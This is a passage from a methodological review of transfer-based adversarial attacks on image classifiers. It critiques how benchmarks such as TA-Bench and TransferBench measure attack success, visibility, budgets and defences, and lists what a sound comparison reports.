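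RFA and DRA improve I-FGSM the most, but they are the worst additions to the combination, where they make the attack weaker than it is with an ordinary ResNet-50. The perturbation budget of 8 may put them at a disadvantage, since smoother surrogates usually take larger perturbations to fool. The best-performing method, MBA, is Li and colleagues' own earlier work, but they tuned the settings of every method on separate images.

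Wang and colleagues recommend comparing attacks only within a category, such as gradient methods or input transformations, but attacks in the same category can require different amounts of computation. For example, Wang and colleagues class variance tuning as a gradient method, although it requires far more computation than most other gradient methods. Zhao and colleagues class it as an input transformation.

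### Counting images the victim already gets wrong

The benchmark counts an attack as successful whenever the victim's label differs from the true one. This inflates the rates on any victim that makes many mistakes without an attack. If a victim mislabels a share e of unaltered images and a share s of altered ones, the share of correctly labelled images that the attack spoils is about

$$\text{net success} = \frac{s - e}{1 - e}$$

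provided that the images it got wrong before stay wrong.

The correction matters most for the benchmark's adversarially trained victim, which was trained with Wong and colleagues' one-step method with random starts. Attacks as different as FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM all score between 39.7% and 40.6% on it, and most others score between 40% and 50%. The benchmark gives no error rate for this model on unaltered images, but the lowest score of any untargeted attack is 38.4%, so its ordinary error is probably about that high. If e is 38%, MI-FGSM's 40.6% becomes a net success of 4%, and MEF's 47.6% becomes 15%. The raw figures therefore make the model look much weaker than it is. They also make the two attacks look similar, although MEF's net success is nearly four times MI-FGSM's.

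The figures from Zhao and colleagues show the same effect without any guesswork. Their adversarially trained victim model labels 77.8% of the unaltered images correctly, an error rate of 22.2%. The attacks barely changed that rate, which was 22.1% after PGD, 22.6% after MI-FGSM and 22.9% after DIM.

The benchmark's randomised-smoothing victim seems to have an error rate of about 26% on clean images. Together, the clean-image errors of these two models add about five points to every attack's average, and white-box success on the surrogate adds nearly eight. Almost half of I-FGSM's 27.7% average therefore comes from these sources rather than from transfer.

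Li and colleagues use only images that every victim labels correctly, so that existing errors don't count as successful attacks. *BlackboxBench* (2023) instead counts a success whenever the attack changes the victim's label. An attack that does nothing therefore scores zero, but changing one wrong label to another, or to the right one, counts as a success.

A paper can also misstate the size of an improvement. In their paper on variance tuning, Wang and He report an average success rate of 90.1% for their best attack against nine defences, compared with 85.1% for the best earlier attack. This is a gain of 5.0 percentage points, or 5.9% in relative terms, but the abstract mistakenly gives the improvement as 85.1%.

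### Victims, weights and image files

Many papers test only on ResNets and Inception networks, and Li and colleagues warn that this leads to different conclusions about which attack is best. Even in the 2026 benchmark, none of the eight undefended models is newer than 2021. That benchmark is also limited by its heavy use of ResNet-50 as the surrogate, since attackers in TA-Bench usually did better with a transformer. There, the combination described above plus SGM, which favours gradients through a network's shortcuts, reduced the other nine models' accuracy to 32.0% with a ResNet-50 surrogate and 28.8% with a ViT.

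Two papers that both report attacks on "ResNet-50" may use different weights. The software library torchvision has replaced its weights for several ResNets with versions trained with stronger data augmentation. Wang and colleagues report that these newer weights resist attacks better, and recommend using them.

Deployed victims also preprocess images before classifying them. A typical ResNet-50 service resizes the picture to 256 by 256 pixels and crops the middle 224 by 224. Many studies skip this step. When Li and colleagues included it, the victims' average accuracy against I-FGSM rose from 86.2% to 87.8%, so skipping it makes the victims look slightly more vulnerable than they are.

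Some studies evaluate adversarial images without first rounding their colour values to the whole numbers that an 8-bit image file can store. For example, an attack with steps of 1.6 can raise a colour value by 3.2, which becomes 3 when the image is saved. Wang and colleagues advise saving images as PNG or JPG files before testing. Rounding alone probably matters little at a budget of 16, because it changes each value by at most 0.5 and in no consistent direction. It matters more for very small perturbations, and JPEG compression changes the image much more than rounding does.

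### Equal budgets, unequal visibility

Two perturbations with the same budget can differ greatly in how visible they are. Zhao and colleagues measured visibility in five ways. One is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which can be converted into a typical change per colour value:

$$\text{typical change} \approx 255 \times 10^{-\text{PSNR}/20}$$

LPIPS, another of the five measures, compares two images by the features a neural network extracts from them. The Fréchet Inception distance compares sets of images. For all three measures in the table, higher values mean a more conspicuous change. The success rates are averages over the four undefended victim models, at a perturbation budget of 16.

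| Attack | Success (%) | Typical change (colour steps) | LPIPS | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 54.3 | 10.0 | 0.175 | 34 |
| MI-FGSM | 62.8 | 14.6 | 0.290 | 48 |
| Variance tuning | 72.7 | 11.0 | 0.200 | 52 |
| DIM | 76.2 | 10.2 | 0.176 | 66 |
| CDA, a trained generator | 94.6 | 15.7 | 0.337 | 1,099 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that attacks that transfer better tend to be easier to see. DIM is a partial exception, since it transfers better than MI-FGSM and changes the image less by every measure except the Fréchet distance. To match PGD's typical change, MI-FGSM would need a budget of about 11. The benchmark adds its transformations to MI-FGSM, so momentum probably makes the benchmark's perturbations more visible as well.

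Ten graduate students judged 3,000 pairs of altered images, made from ten photographs, and rated those from generators lowest for quality. Images from generators are also easy to recognise. A ResNet-18 that Zhao and colleagues trained to tell 24 attacks apart was right 60% of the time, compared with 4% by chance, and it identified every generator's images with 100% accuracy. The attacked models labelled almost all the images from CDA, one of the generators, as "harp", so an operator might notice the attack from the labels alone.

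Changing the budget can change which attack does better. With a budget of 16, CDA fooled a ViT 82.1% of the time and DIM 36.9%. With a budget of 8, the rates were 15.9% for CDA and 20.7% for DIM. This may help explain why Zhao and colleagues rank generators first at 16, while in TA-Bench, at 8, the combination of simple changes beat all the generators. The comparison at 16 also favours most of the generators because they trained against a ResNet-152, while the other attacks used a ResNet-50.

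### Defences under different kinds of attack

The ranking of defences depends on the attack used, just as the ranking of attacks depends on the defence. In tests by Zhao and colleagues with NRP as the defence, the classifier mislabelled 93.3% of the images from one momentum attack but only 2.0% of those from GAP, a generator, which is lower than the 9.8% error on unaltered images. They explain that NRP was trained on smooth, object-like perturbations, so it removes those well and fine-grained ones badly. DiffPure, which relies on added noise, removes fine-grained perturbations well and smooth ones badly. A test that used only one type of perturbation would therefore make one of these defences look far better than the other.

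Strong adversarial training protected more consistently. The main exception was RFA with a surrogate trained under an L∞ bound, which fooled the adversarially trained model 62.0% of the time, while no other attack exceeded 26%. A defence also needs to be tested at the perturbation budget it was designed for. PubDef mislabelled 85.5% of DIM's images at a budget of 16, but its designers had tested it at 4.

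### TransferBench: do a few queries help?

Some attacks combine several surrogates with a handful of queries to the victim. For a targeted attack with m surrogates, the attacker first solves

$$x^*(w) = \arg\min_{\|x^* - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \sum_{k=1}^{m} w_k\, J_k(x^*, y^*)$$

for some set of weights w, then sends the image to the victim and uses the answer to adjust the weights. The search has only as many dimensions as there are surrogates, which keeps the number of queries small. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), which introduced the attack BASES, reports targeted success with 20 surrogates and three queries on average, at least 30 times fewer than earlier methods needed.

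*TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the adjustment helps by comparing eight published attacks of this kind with simple baselines in 17 settings on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The original papers had used between 3 and 20 surrogates, which made their results hard to compare. *TransferBench* uses surrogates from either the same family as the victim or different families, and some of its victims are robust.

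Adjusting the weights on the surrogates never improved on a plain average. Brau and colleagues report that an attacker did better by keeping the same weights for every attempt and querying the victim only to check whether an image had worked. Repeated attempts can look like successful refinement. If each attempt independently has a 40% chance of success, at least one of three will succeed 78% of the time, even if the attacker learns nothing from the victim's answers.

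The choice of surrogates mattered much more. Success was high when they came from the victim's own model family and dropped sharply when they did not, and robust victims remained hard to fool. This also suggests that a plain average with the same number of attempts might have done as well as BASES on the robust Swin-L.

### What a sound comparison reports

These results suggest what a paper on a new attack or defence should include:

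- The number of gradients per image, and the result of a plain average over the same number.
- Success after different numbers of steps. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, momentum attacks peaked within about ten steps and then got worse, while the other iterative attacks needed more.
- Separate results for every victim, with its error on unaltered images and with white-box success kept out of the average.
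- The exact weights, the victim's preprocessing, and the file format of the altered images.
- At least two budgets and a measure of visibility.
- For attacks that use queries, the number of attempts, and a baseline that makes as many attempts without adjusting anything.
- For defences, both smooth and fine-grained perturbations, and attacks from adversarially trained surrogates.
- The variation between repeated runs. Zhao and colleagues repeated their tests five times on 1,000 images and found standard deviations of up to 1.3 points for attacks with random elements. None of the papers that introduced their 23 attacks had included such an analysis.

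None of the three large benchmarks meets all these conditions. Wang and colleagues cover the most attacks but do not give each attack the same number of gradient computations. Zhao and colleagues match that number only within a category, so a transformation attack computes 250 gradients per image while MI-FGSM computes ten. Li and colleagues have the best-matched baselines, but their main tests attack only undefended models.
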